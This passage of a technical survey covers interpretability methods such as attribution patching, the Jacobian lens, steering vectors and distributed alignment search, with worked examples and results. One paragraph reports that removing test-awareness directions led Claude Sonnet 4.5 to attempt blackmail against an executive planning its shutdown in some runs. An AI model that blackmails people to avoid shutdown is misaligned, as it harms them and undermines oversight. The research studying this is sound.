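Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with h. For the product of two units at (2, 1), a change of (1, 1) raises the score by 4, from 2 to 6. The gradient term accounts for 3 of this increase, and the Hessian term accounts for the other 1.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares these estimates with actual patching in models with up to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. The estimates in the last column include the Hessian term at five points along the path.

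| Model and task | Gradient at one point | Gradient averaged over 10 points | Five-step Hessian correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, naming the recipient | 14.8% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2, naming the recipient | 18.1% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, naming the recipient | 19.8% | too costly | 3.5% |
| GPT-2, choosing a larger number | 44.1% | 33.0% | 23.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, recalling a fact | 51.7% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
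| Pythia 410M, recalling a fact | 68.7% | 63.9% | 64.4% |

The linear estimate is thus fairly good on some tasks and poor on others. The replacement inputs may partly explain the difference, since the recipient task swapped names while the other two inserted a random token. The persistent errors in the bottom rows are puzzling because the gradient must reproduce the real change exactly when averaged over enough points. An error of 64% after ten points suggests either very abrupt changes along the path or a mismatch between the estimated and measured interventions.

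Most of the curvature came from later layers, not from the component's own non-linear function. Zhang and Wang found that these two sources of curvature were almost uncorrelated, so inspecting the component alone won't reveal whether its estimate is reliable. In GPT-2, one attention head known to take part in the recipient task ranked 7th by actual effect but 27th by the gradient estimate, which was too small by a factor of 4.4.

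Gradient estimates can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that estimates for connections between components explained only 27% of the variation in their actual effects and were about twice as large as those effects on average. For the most extreme connection, the response flattened as the patch grew, so the initial slope overestimated the effect. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and actual effects (r = 0.089) in a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions.

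Averaging over prompts doesn't necessarily reduce the error. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2 and that each component tended to err in the same way on every prompt. This consistency makes the errors correctable, and on factual recall, corrections learned from exact measurements on a few prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79%.

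A linear description can also match the output exactly and still predict changes badly. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze the non-linear factors in several language models at their values for one input. Multiplying the resulting matrices by that input reproduced the output almost perfectly, which multiplying by the ordinary Jacobian (the matrix of gradients for all the outputs) did not. However, the matrices worked only for that input. The same happens with the function h². Freezing one factor at h = 3 gives 3h, which correctly equals 9 at that point. At h = 4, it gives 12 instead of 16. The ordinary gradient at h = 3 is 6, which predicts 9 + 6 = 15.

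### Sensitivity to realistic directions in GPT-2

*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) measured how perturbing GPT-2's activations changed its loss, the error in its next-token predictions. Perturbations of the same length could differ in effect by up to a factor of about 1,000, depending on direction. The gradient estimate predicted the effect much better than length did, especially for small perturbations and in later layers.

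Olmo and colleagues also found that, from layer 3 onwards, the loss changed more steeply along differences between real activation vectors than along random directions, including random directions drawn to match the covariance of real activations. They take this as evidence that the model is especially sensitive along the directions it uses to represent variables.

Daniel (2024) tested finite steps of up to 101 units in GPT-2 small, using about 2 million tokens, and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. In layer 6, two real activation vectors are 81.59 units apart on average, so a realistic change can be tens of units long.

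Uniformly random directions had much less effect than differences between two real activation vectors from other text. But differences between two synthetic vectors, drawn at random with the same covariance as real ones, had almost as much effect as the real differences. Most of the apparent sensitivity to real directions therefore came from activations varying far more along some directions than others.

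Steps from the current activation vector towards another real one had an even larger effect. Such a step also shrinks the current vector, so it both removes what the model has already computed and adds something new. Daniel argues that earlier experiments overstated the importance of real directions because they included this removal.

The two studies reach different conclusions about whether real differences stand out from covariance-matched ones, perhaps because one measured slopes and the other measured average effects over long steps. Both conclude that uniformly random directions are a weak control. In a layer with 768 units, geometry alone makes the slope along the gradient about 28 times the slope along a typical random direction. A covariance-matched control at realistic step lengths is a harder test, because the gradient direction has no guaranteed advantage once the response is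 no longer linear.

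## Gradient-derived directions in language models

Computing a gradient requires a score to differentiate, and researchers have tried several in language models. Some use the error of a probe that takes the activations as input. Others use the probability of a whole sentence or the average score of a single word. The choice of score determines what the resulting direction means and whether the same direction can be used for every input.

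| Method | Score | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient through a linear probe | The probe's error on a chosen label | One line for all inputs, with a varying sign and step size |
| Gradient through a multi-layer probe | The probe's error on a chosen label | A new one for each input |
| Plug and Play | A separate model's rating of the text | A new one for each text |
| Optimised steering vector | The probability of a target sentence | A new one for each sentence |
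| Jacobian lens | A word's output score, averaged over many texts | One per word and layer, for all inputs |

The Jacobian lens dates from 2026. The other methods date from 2018 to 2022 and are its forerunners.

### Editing activations through a probe

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) tested whether a language model uses the information that a probe can read. The model, a recurrent network, had to match a verb to a subject several words earlier, as in "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests". The researchers trained probes to predict from the network's internal state whether the main verb should be singular or plural. On sentences where the network went on to prefer the wrong verb form, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, so the researchers intervened there.

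After the network had read the subject, they paused it and compared the probe's prediction with the correct answer. They computed the gradient of the probe's error with respect to the activations, took one step that reduced the error, and let the network read the rest of the sentence from the altered state. For a linear probe with weights w, the step is

h′ = h + η(y − p)w

Here p is the probability that the probe gives to "plural", y is 1 if the correct answer is plural and 0 if it is singular, and η is the step size, which was 0.5. If the correct answer is plural, the activations move by 0.4w when p is 0.2, but by only 0.05w when p is 0.9. If the correct answer is singular and p is 0.8, they move by −0.4w. The edits to different sentences therefore all lie along the same line.

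The network's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on 41 ordinary sentences, a gain of only three sentences. On 369 nonsense variants, which kept the grammar but replaced the words, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, a gain of 18 sentences. In the example above, the edit hardly changed the log-probability of "suggests" (from −5.75 to −5.69) but lowered that of the incorrect "suggest" from −5.70 to −6.44. The edit also made probes for grammatical number more accurate several words later, even in parts of the network that the researchers had not edited directly.

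The higher accuracy is evidence that the network uses something along the probe's direction. It doesn't mean that the network became better at grammar, because the edit uses the correct answer. Giulianelli and colleagues compared the edited network with the unedited one, but not with one given a random edit of the same size.

In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) studied BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They used sentences with two correct readings so that they could push the same activations toward either reading. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the blank can be "was" if only the dog is falling, or "were" if the boy is falling too. They trained probes to recover a sentence's parse tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure. One kind of probe estimated the distance between two words in the tree, and another estimated each word's depth.

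For each sentence, they altered the activations until the probe's output matched one reading, then started again from the original activations and did the same for the other reading. They used many small gradient steps and stopped only after 5,000 consecutive steps without improvement. Some of their probes had two or three layers. The gradient of such a probe changes with the activations, so the edit differs from sentence to sentence.

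With a three-layer distance probe, edits towards the plural reading made plural verbs significantly more likely at layers including 6 to 14. At layers 4 to 21, these edits raised the probability of plural verbs more than edits towards the singular reading did. Edits made with the depth probe had no consistent effect, although that probe also decoded the structure well.

Probes could also detect structure in a version of BERT trained to answer questions, but editing that structure had small and inconsistent effects. Tucker and colleagues suggest that this version doesn't use the structure, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The optimisation only has to change the probe's output, so it could alter features that the model doesn't use and miss the ones it does.

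### Steering with an attribute score

A gradient can also come from a model that rates the text. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, wanted to produce text with a chosen attribute, such as a positive tone, without retraining the language model. Their method aims at the distribution

p(x|a) ∝ p(x) p(a|x)

where x is the text and a is the attribute. The language model supplies p(x), which keeps the text fluent, and a separate attribute model supplies p(a|x). Suppose the language model gives two continuations probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the attribute model gives them 0.1 and 0.9 for positive tone. The products are 0.06 and 0.36, so after rescaling, the second continuation has a probability of 0.86.

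No one can calculate this product for every possible text, so the method uses the gradient of the attribute model's score to adjust the language model's hidden states during generation. *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (2022) gives the number of gradient steps as about ten and notes that users can switch to a new attribute by replacing the attribute model, or ask for several attributes at once by combining models.

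The gradient of the attribute score depends on the text, so a direction computed for one text may not suit another. The method was designed to control the output rather than explain the network, so a successful edit doesn't show that the network normally represents a positive tone along that direction.

### Optimising one vector for one sentence

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, took optimisation further. They looked for a single vector z that would make GPT-2 write a particular sentence when added to its activations. For a sentence with words x_1 to x_T, they maximised

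Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}, z)

They started from a random z and repeatedly updated it by gradient descent, with the model's weights frozen. To test the result, they gave GPT-2 only z and a marker for the start of a sentence, and took its most likely next word at each step. They compared the output with the target using BLEU, a score that counts matching sequences of words and reaches 100 for a perfect copy.

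| Where they added z | At every position | At the first position only |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 33.99 | – |
| Layer 6 of 12, after attention | 100.0 | 99.80 |
| Layer 7 of 12, after the MLP | 100.0 | 99.25 |
| Just before the output | 6.72 | – |

Adding z just once, in the middle of the network, could thus make the model reproduce a sentence almost perfectly. The researchers worried that z might only be storing the sentence. It has room to, since 768 numbers at 16-bit precision take up 1,536 bytes and a 128-word sentence takes about 900 bytes as text. They therefore also tested sentences with shuffled words and strings of random words. Recovery was worse for shuffled sentences and worst for random words, so it depends partly on what the model has already learned about English.

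The solution is also not unique, since many nearby vectors can recover the same sentence. For 63 of 64 sentences, all eight runs of the optimisation, each starting from a different random vector, found a z that recovered the sentence. The eight solutions for a sentence lay close together, and their average worked almost as well, with a BLEU score of 99.4.

A vector for one sentence gives little information about how the model handles others. To find a more general direction, Subramani and colleagues used gradients to find a vector for each of 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews, then took the difference between the two groups' averages. They added multiples of this difference to the vectors for new sentences. At 1.5 times the difference, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". In the opposite direction, "the taste is excellent!" didn't change at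 a multiple of 1, turned into repetitive text at 1.5 and became "the taste is unpleasant" at 2.

### How the Jacobian lens gives each word a direction

The Jacobian lens averages the gradients themselves. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) designed it to find directions that make a model more disposed to produce a given word, now or later in the text (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). They tested it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compare the directions to the "global workspace" in a theory of conscious access in the brain, but take no position on subjective experience.

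Let h_ℓ,t be the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and let h_final,t′ be the residual stream after the last layer at position t′. A small change to h_ℓ,t can affect the final stream at the same position and at every later one. The Jacobian ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t contains the rates of these changes, and the lens is its average:

J_ℓ = average over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts of ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t

The average runs over all starting positions t, all positions t′ from t to the end of the text, and 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training data. This gives one square matrix for each layer.

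To score possible next words, the model multiplies its normalised final vector by an *unembedding* matrix W_U, which has one row u_w for each word w in the vocabulary. (Some entries are fragments of words.) The direction for w at layer ℓ is the matching row of W_U J_ℓ:

v_w,ℓ = J_ℓᵀu_w

The vector v_w,ℓ is the average, over positions and prompts, of the gradient of u_w·h_final, the word's score before normalisation. Suppose J_ℓ has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and u_w is (3, 1). Then v_w,ℓ is 3 × (1, 2) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 7). The *logit lens*, an older method, skips the Jacobian and applies u_w directly to the middle layers. In this example it would use (3, 1), which points in quite a different direction.

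Averaging the gradient over many prompts separates the general tendency to say a word from the way a particular text uses it. In a question about the number of legs on a spider, activating "spider" raises the score of "8", so the gradient for "8" on that prompt would partly point towards the direction for "spider". Over 1,000 unrelated prompts, this connection should mostly disappear. As with any averaged gradient, though, opposite effects in different contexts can cancel.

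To read an activation vector, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ, apply the model's usual output steps and list the highest-scoring words. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly uninterpretable. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the lens fails there or those layers contain nothing the model could put into words. In the last few layers, the two lenses give very similar results.

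### Swapping one word's direction for another's

The main intervention exchanges two words and leaves everything perpendicular to their directions unchanged. If V is the matrix with columns v_s and v_t, and V† is its pseudoinverse, then

c = V†h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ swaps the two entries of c. The pseudoinverse matters because the directions overlap. Take v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2.6, 0.8, 5). The activation vector contains 2 of v_s, 1 of v_t and an unrelated part (0, 0, 5), so c = (2, 1). After the swap, it contains 1 of v_s and 2 of v_t, which gives (2.2, 1.6, 5). Simple projections would have given 2.6 and 2.2, counting the overlap twice.

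In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was prompted to think of a sport and then name it. It normally answered "Soccer", but after swapping the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, it answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, swaps like this moved the new word into the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. This result partly follows from the method, which computes each direction from gradients of the corresponding word's score.

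Questions with an unstated intermediate step are a better test. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" does not contain the word "spider", but "spider" appears in the lens at intermediate layers. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. The way the "ant" direction is constructed does not guarantee this result. On 50 such questions, the swap made the matching answer the model's first choice in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

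The "spider" direction might already have contained a little of "8". To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate words with swapping the answers at different depths. The intermediate swap took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network, which suggests the model used "spider" before it had worked out "8".

They also tested whether other directions for the same concept would work as well. They computed a vector for each concept from examples, without using the lens, and split it in two. One part was the closest match they could build from 16 or 25 lens directions, and the other was the remainder. They repeated the swaps with each part. As a further control, they swapped the remainder while holding the concept's lens coordinates at their normal values in every layer, so later layers couldn't restore the concept along the lens directions.

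| Swap along | Naming an item: new word in top five | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part built from lens directions | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The first column needs some caution because the remainder is nearly perpendicular to the removed lens directions, so by design a small step along it has little average effect on the scores of those words. The second column is more informative, again because the answer is a different word from the concept. In that column, the remainder still changed 28% of answers, and most of this effect depended on later layers adding the concept back along the lens directions.

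A single direction could also affect answers to several kinds of question. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent to match. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap made the matching answer the model's first choice 76 times, and doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. They tended to fail when the original word was only weakly present in the lens, so the model may store small numbers along directions that the lens doesn't find.

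### Readable directions that some tasks ignore

The same direction can matter for one task and not for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" at the positions of the accompanying question. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Results for eight passages followed this pattern, although "Spanish" was about equally readable in every task.

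Another experiment used text with lines of a fixed width. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, the model answered 46, and swapping the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed its answer to 65. When the model only had to continue the text, it broke lines at about the right place, even though no numbers appeared in the lens and the swap had no effect. It must have kept track of the width in some other form. So a null result from one of these directions doesn't show that the model lacks the information or doesn't use it.

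### Injecting and removing directions

In the injection experiments, Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. While the model read this message, they added one word's direction to the residual stream. When they added the direction for "lightning", the model reported detecting lightning. The word did not appear in the answer until the model had to name the thought, so the injection did more than raise the word's probability everywhere.

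Across 100 concepts, the model reported the injected word in most trials. Injecting a concept vector without its lens part rarely worked, even at several times the strength. Disabling the 1% of attention heads that best relayed lens directions between positions reduced the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers did not reduce the rate.

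For the ablation, they removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next words so that the ablation wouldn't simply delete the answer. Each word has a fixed direction at each layer, but the set of directions they removed varied by position.

Removing these directions over the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on the two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage hardly changed, but performance on translation, summarising and completing analogies fell well below that of the intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on arithmetic word problems fell much less if the model wrote out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text. For most words in ordinary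 text, removing the directions changed the model's predictions much less than it did on the two-step questions.

A more targeted ablation removed the directions for 28 words and fragments such as "fake", "fictional" and "benchmark". In the invented scenario used for the test, an AI system that has the means to blackmail an executive learns that he plans to shut it down. Without the ablation, Sonnet 4.5 said in 71% of its responses that the scenario was a test, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. With the ablation, it said so in 3% of its responses and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds. A comparison with unaltered runs can't rule out that removing 28 other directions would have had some of the same effect.

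### A small share of the variance

The lens directions account for only a small part of the model's activity. The vocabulary has more words than the residual stream has units, so enough word directions could rebuild almost any activation vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allowed only a few at a time, with positive weights, and compared the fit with that of an equally large set of random directions. In the middle layers, about 25 word directions improved the fit more than random ones did, but they explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what the random directions explained.

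The lens part was also a small share of individual concept vectors, with a median of 6–7% of their variance in the naming and injection experiments and typically 10–15% for the intermediate steps in the two-step questions. In the two-step questions, it changed more than twice as many answers as the remainder did.

Variance measures how far the activations usually spread along a direction, while a gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change along it. A direction can therefore have low variance and still strongly affect the output. A method that selects the directions of greatest variance would probably miss such directions.

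Later layers respond unusually strongly to lens directions. In the middle of the network, the next MLP amplified these directions about ten times as much as random directions. It did not similarly amplify the output directions of individual MLP units from the previous layer. This is partly expected, because averaging gradients favours directions whose effects persist to the output.

The lens also has no direction for a concept that takes several vocabulary entries to name, unless one extends the method. In the early part of the middle layers, the sparse autoencoder directions that aligned best with the lens were amplified even more than the lens directions themselves. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the lens only approximates the directions the model uses.

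### Jacobian directions at image positions

Outside researchers have since applied the lens to a language model adapted to take images as input. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters that cannot process images by itself. They trained only a small adapter between the two, which turns each image patch into a vector that the language model processes like a word. They then computed Jacobian directions for words such as "dog" and "cat", averaging over 23 images instead of 1,000 text prompts.

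On a photograph of a dog on grass, the logit lens scored "grass" higher than "dog" almost everywhere in the early layers. With the Jacobian lens, "dog" scored higher on the patches that showed the dog from layer 12 onward, while "grass" still scored higher on the grass patches. A stricter test used six photographs of dogs and six of cats to check whether "dog" scored higher than "cat" on the right patches. The Jacobian lens could distinguish the two animals from the first layer onward. This is earlier than in Claude, but choosing between two words is an easier test than ranking the whole vocabulary.

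To test whether the directions also affected the output, Lee and colleagues added the "cat" direction at the patches that showed a dog, scaled to a fraction α of the average length of the residual stream vectors at those patches. With α = 0.2, the score for "cat" overtook the score for "dog" in 22 to 24 of 24 trials (12 images, each at two layers), and the model's written answers changed to "cat". The model still reported the dog's colour correctly in 11 of 12 trials, so the edit left at least one other property intact. The reverse change, from cat to dog, also worked.

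In control tests at the same strength, a random direction, the word's unembedding row and the difference between the average activations for cats and dogs each changed at most one of 24 trials. Adding the "cat" direction to the words of the question instead of the image changed none. But comparing directions at equal strength favours the Jacobian direction, because it comes from the gradients of the word's own score, and the other directions might have needed larger steps.

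Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment on three smaller Qwen3 language models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and the same kind of adapter. These models also identified the animals correctly, but adding the "cat" direction changed the result of at most one of 12 trials at any strength.

The paper gives two accounts of how readable the directions were in these models. One passage says that the image could be read from the directions even though no dose changed the output, which would clearly show that a direction can be readable without giving control. Elsewhere, the paper calls the readings weak. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the lens distinguished dogs from cats only slightly, and less so in deeper layers. In the smallest model, it distinguished them only in the last layers. If the lens barely worked in these models, the failure to steer them is less surprising.

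Averaging over 23 images could have hidden directions that differed between images, so Lee and colleagues also computed a separate direction for each image and position. These directions made steering stronger in GLM-5.2, where it already worked, but didn't make it work in the Qwen3 models. The models differ in family and training as well as size, and Lee and colleagues say that four models are too few to tell which of these explains the different results.

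## Directions computed from examples

The cat-minus-dog difference that Lee and colleagues used as a control belongs to a second family of directions. To compute these, researchers record activations on inputs with and without some property, then look for a direction that separates the two groups. The basic versions don't use gradients of the model's output, so the calculation doesn't depend on what later layers do with the activations.

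### Means and probes

The *difference-in-means* direction is the average activation vector over examples with a given property minus the average over examples without it, scaled to length one. If the first average is (3, 1) and the second is (2, 1), the direction is (1, 0). The method needs one run of the network per example and no training.

The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones, so the second set must be chosen as carefully as the first. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, computed directions for moral concerns such as care and loyalty in 14 models. For part of this work, they compared the moral scenarios with breaches of social convention written in the same format. If they had used neutral text instead, the directions might have partly represented bad behaviour in general.

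A linear probe gives another direction. It estimates the probability of the property as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

and training adjusts w and b until the estimates fit the examples. The direction is w scaled to length one. Training a probe does use gradients, but they are gradients of the probe's error, not of the network's output.

### Encoding and readout directions

A small example shows why these directions need not agree with the gradient. Suppose two units carry a signal s and an unrelated variable d:

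x1 = s + d  x2 = d

Later layers compute x1 − x2, which cancels d and leaves s. If d has the same average in examples where s is 1 and examples where s is 0, the mean difference between the two sets is (1, 0), because s affects only the first unit. The gradient of the output is (1, −1), because the later layers subtract the second unit. The mean difference is an *encoding* direction, along which activity varies when s changes, and the gradient is a *readout* direction, which describes how later layers extract s.

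The table starts from s = 2 and d = 1, and shows what later layers would read after several interventions.

| Intervention | New (x1, x2) | s, read as x1 − x2 | d, read as x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Step of length 1 along the mean difference | (4, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Step of length 1 along the gradient | (3.71, 0.29) | 3.41 | 0.29 |
| Remove the component along the mean difference | (0, 1) | −1 | 1 |
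| Remove the component along the gradient | (2, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Measure s along the gradient, subtract it along the mean difference | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

For steering, a step along the gradient changes the output by 1.41, compared with 1 for a step of the same length along the mean difference, but it also changes d, which the mean difference leaves alone. For ablation, neither direction is satisfactory by itself. Removing the component along (1, 0) deletes both s and d from the first unit, so the later layers still subtract d and get −1. Removing the gradient direction sets the output to 0, as intended, but doubles d. Only the method in the last row removes s without changing d, and it needs one vector for measuring and another for editing.

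As in the earlier TCAV example, a probe trained to recover s would cancel d and so arrive at (1, −1). Haufe and colleagues drew attention to this problem in brain imaging in 2014. The remedy, as given in *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, is to convert the probe's weights w into an encoding pattern a:

a = Σw

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. If s and d are independent and each has a variance of 1, Σ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), which is the mean difference again. If all units varied independently and by the same amount, the conversion would leave the direction unchanged, and probes and mean differences would agree.

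The probe matches the gradient here only because the network happens to compute s, unlike the network in the TCAV example.

The mean difference also shifts if the examples are confounded, meaning that another variable differs between the two groups. If d were on average 0.5 higher in the examples with s = 1 than in the others, the difference would be (1.5, 0.5), and steering along it would raise both s and d. Matched pairs of examples that differ only in s would avoid this.

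### Sparse autoencoders use two vectors per feature

A sparse autoencoder learns from unlabelled activations. It first encodes an activation vector as a long list z of feature values, then decodes the list into an approximation of the original:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

In several of the comparisons below, σ sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. Training penalises both the squared distance between h and ĥ and the number of nonzero features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it contributes to the reconstruction.

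Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, cite Haufe and colleagues as the reason to treat the decoder vector as the feature's direction. To steer, they hold feature f at a chosen value α and add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The edit then simplifies to

h′ = h + (α − z_f) d_f

where d_f is the decoder vector. If a feature had the encoder (1, −1) and the decoder (1, 0), setting α to 0 would produce the last row of the table.

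Researchers still have to find out what each feature stands for. Yu and colleagues did this by selecting the features whose decoder vectors had the highest cosine similarity to a mean-difference direction for a moral concern. They then steered with the sum of those decoder vectors. They report that these sums and the original mean differences both shifted the models' moral judgements in the expected direction.

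### Distributed alignment search

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) chooses a direction by the result of an intervention. It runs the network on a base input and a source input, and replaces the base's projection onto v with the source's:

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

The network then continues from h′. If v carries the variable of interest, the network should output the answer for the base input with that variable changed to its value in the source input. Gradient descent adjusts v to produce this output over many pairs of inputs, with the network's weights frozen. To use k directions, the method learns a rotation of the activation space and swaps the first k coordinates of the rotated vectors.

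DAS therefore relies on gradients as much as the optimised vectors of the previous section do, but its objective is different. An optimised steering vector can be any vector that produces the target text, while DAS searches for a line along which the network's own values can be exchanged between inputs.

In the two-unit example, suppose the base has s = 0 and d = 1, so h is (1, 1), and the source has s = 1 and d = 3, so h is (4, 3). The correct output after the swap is 1. Swapping along (1, 0) gives (4, 1) and an output of 3, because the swap also carries over the source's d. Swapping along (0.71, −0.71) gives (1.5, 0.5) and an output of 1. DAS would therefore find the gradient direction. If the base and the source had the same d, both directions would pass, so pairs that differ in irrelevant ways make the test stricter. The successful swap also lowers the second unit from 1 to 0.5, which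 an objective based only on the output does not penalise.

### Sentiment directions

Tigges and colleagues computed a sentiment direction in five ways from short template reviews, such as "I thought this movie was incredible". They used the mean difference, a probe, distributed alignment search (DAS) and two methods that need no labels, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means. PCA finds the direction of greatest variance. With k-means, they split the activations into two clusters and took the difference between the clusters' centres.

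In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the mean difference and the probe had a cosine similarity of 0.99, which suggests that there was little noise to cancel. The DAS direction had a similarity of 0.87 with the mean difference, an angle of about 30 degrees. A random direction had a similarity of at most 0.02 with any of them. Tigges and colleagues interpreted the five directions as noisy approximations of a single direction.

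They then swapped projections between positive and negative reviews in a larger model, Pythia 1.4B, and counted how often the model's verdict flipped. The second set consisted of real film reviews, which they had not used to compute the directions. The table gives each method's result at its best layer.

| Direction | Template reviews flipped | Real reviews flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0% | 53.5% |
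| Mean difference | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% |

All five directions clearly carried sentiment that the model used. DAS had an advantage on the template reviews because it was optimised for this kind of swap. Its lead on the real reviews is more informative, since it flipped three times as many of them as the mean difference did. Directions with similar cosines can thus differ considerably in effect, although the cosines come from a different model and don't show how far apart the directions were in Pythia. Using more directions didn't help DAS. It flipped 49.0% of the real reviews with two directions and only 39.4% with three, probably because the extra directions fitted peculiarities of the templates.

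### The language axis

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) looks for a direction that controls which language a model writes in. It uses 20,000 pairs of sentences in two languages. At each layer, PCA finds 150 directions of high variance, and the language axis is the one that separates the two languages most relative to their spread. The method uses the language labels only to choose among the PCA directions, so the axis may differ from the mean difference.

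Srivastav measured strength in multiples of the average gap between the languages. With a step of five gaps towards Chinese at layer 18 of the 24-layer model Qwen 3.5 2B, 99.4% of the characters in replies to English prompts were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random step of the same length. A five-gap step in the opposite direction reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while a random step left it at 86.6%. Five gaps is far outside the normal range, but three gaps at layer 17 still produced 94.9% Chinese characters with little repetition.

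Switching from English to Spanish also worked, so the effect doesn't depend on a change of script. Steering towards Spanish worked at layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21, whereas steering towards Chinese was difficult at early layers.

Ablation produced a different pattern. Srivastav set the projection onto the axis to the average for the two languages, one layer at a time, while the model answered Chinese prompts. In early and middle layers, this left the share of Chinese characters at 89.0%. In the last layer, it cut the share to 17.6%, and the model answered mostly in English. Later layers may be able to restore the language signal after an early removal, but no layer follows the last one to restore it there. Steering at the last layer tended to produce repetitive loops, though, so interventions there are harder to interpret.

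The comparison with random directions was also less clear in Llama 3.2 1B, where random steps in late layers caused some switching. Srivastav cites earlier work linking other behaviours to directions, including models' refusal to answer.

### Correctness

Correctness is a more abstract property of an answer than its language. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questions paired with correct and incorrect answers. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. They measured how well a direction separated correct from incorrect answers by its *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5, and trained probes reached 0.80 to 0.97.

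Comparing distances to the average correct and average incorrect activations did about as well, after Cho and colleagues reduced the activations to the few dimensions most related to correctness. In GPT-2, 25 labelled examples gave an AUC of 0.69, 90% of the score with the full data. They point out that estimating an average takes fewer examples than estimating a separating boundary.

To test causation, they steered Qwen2 7B along the probe's direction while it answered new questions. The error rate was 61% at a strength of −5, 56% without steering and 52% at +5, a swing of 9.1 percentage points. Steering along a random direction changed the error rate by 0.8 points, and steering perpendicular to the probe's direction changed it by 0.3. Across six models, the swing from the probe's direction ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points. The direction evidently affects the answers, but Qwen2 7B still got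 more than half of the questions wrong even at +5.

Cho and colleagues also erased the direction, after which a new detector's AUC fell to about 0.5 in all five models they tested. This test measures what a linear detector can recover after the erasure, not whether the models' own answers got worse. Cho and colleagues note that it also doesn't show how many dimensions the variable occupies, because removing one direction is in theory always enough to prevent linear detection of a yes-or-no property.

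To estimate the number of dimensions, they ran DAS with up to 32 directions in five models. The best results came with one to five directions, and four of the models did worse at 32. They conclude that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect. The larger searches may instead have overfit their training pairs, as seems to have happened with sentiment, so the figure is better read as the number of directions DAS could use well.

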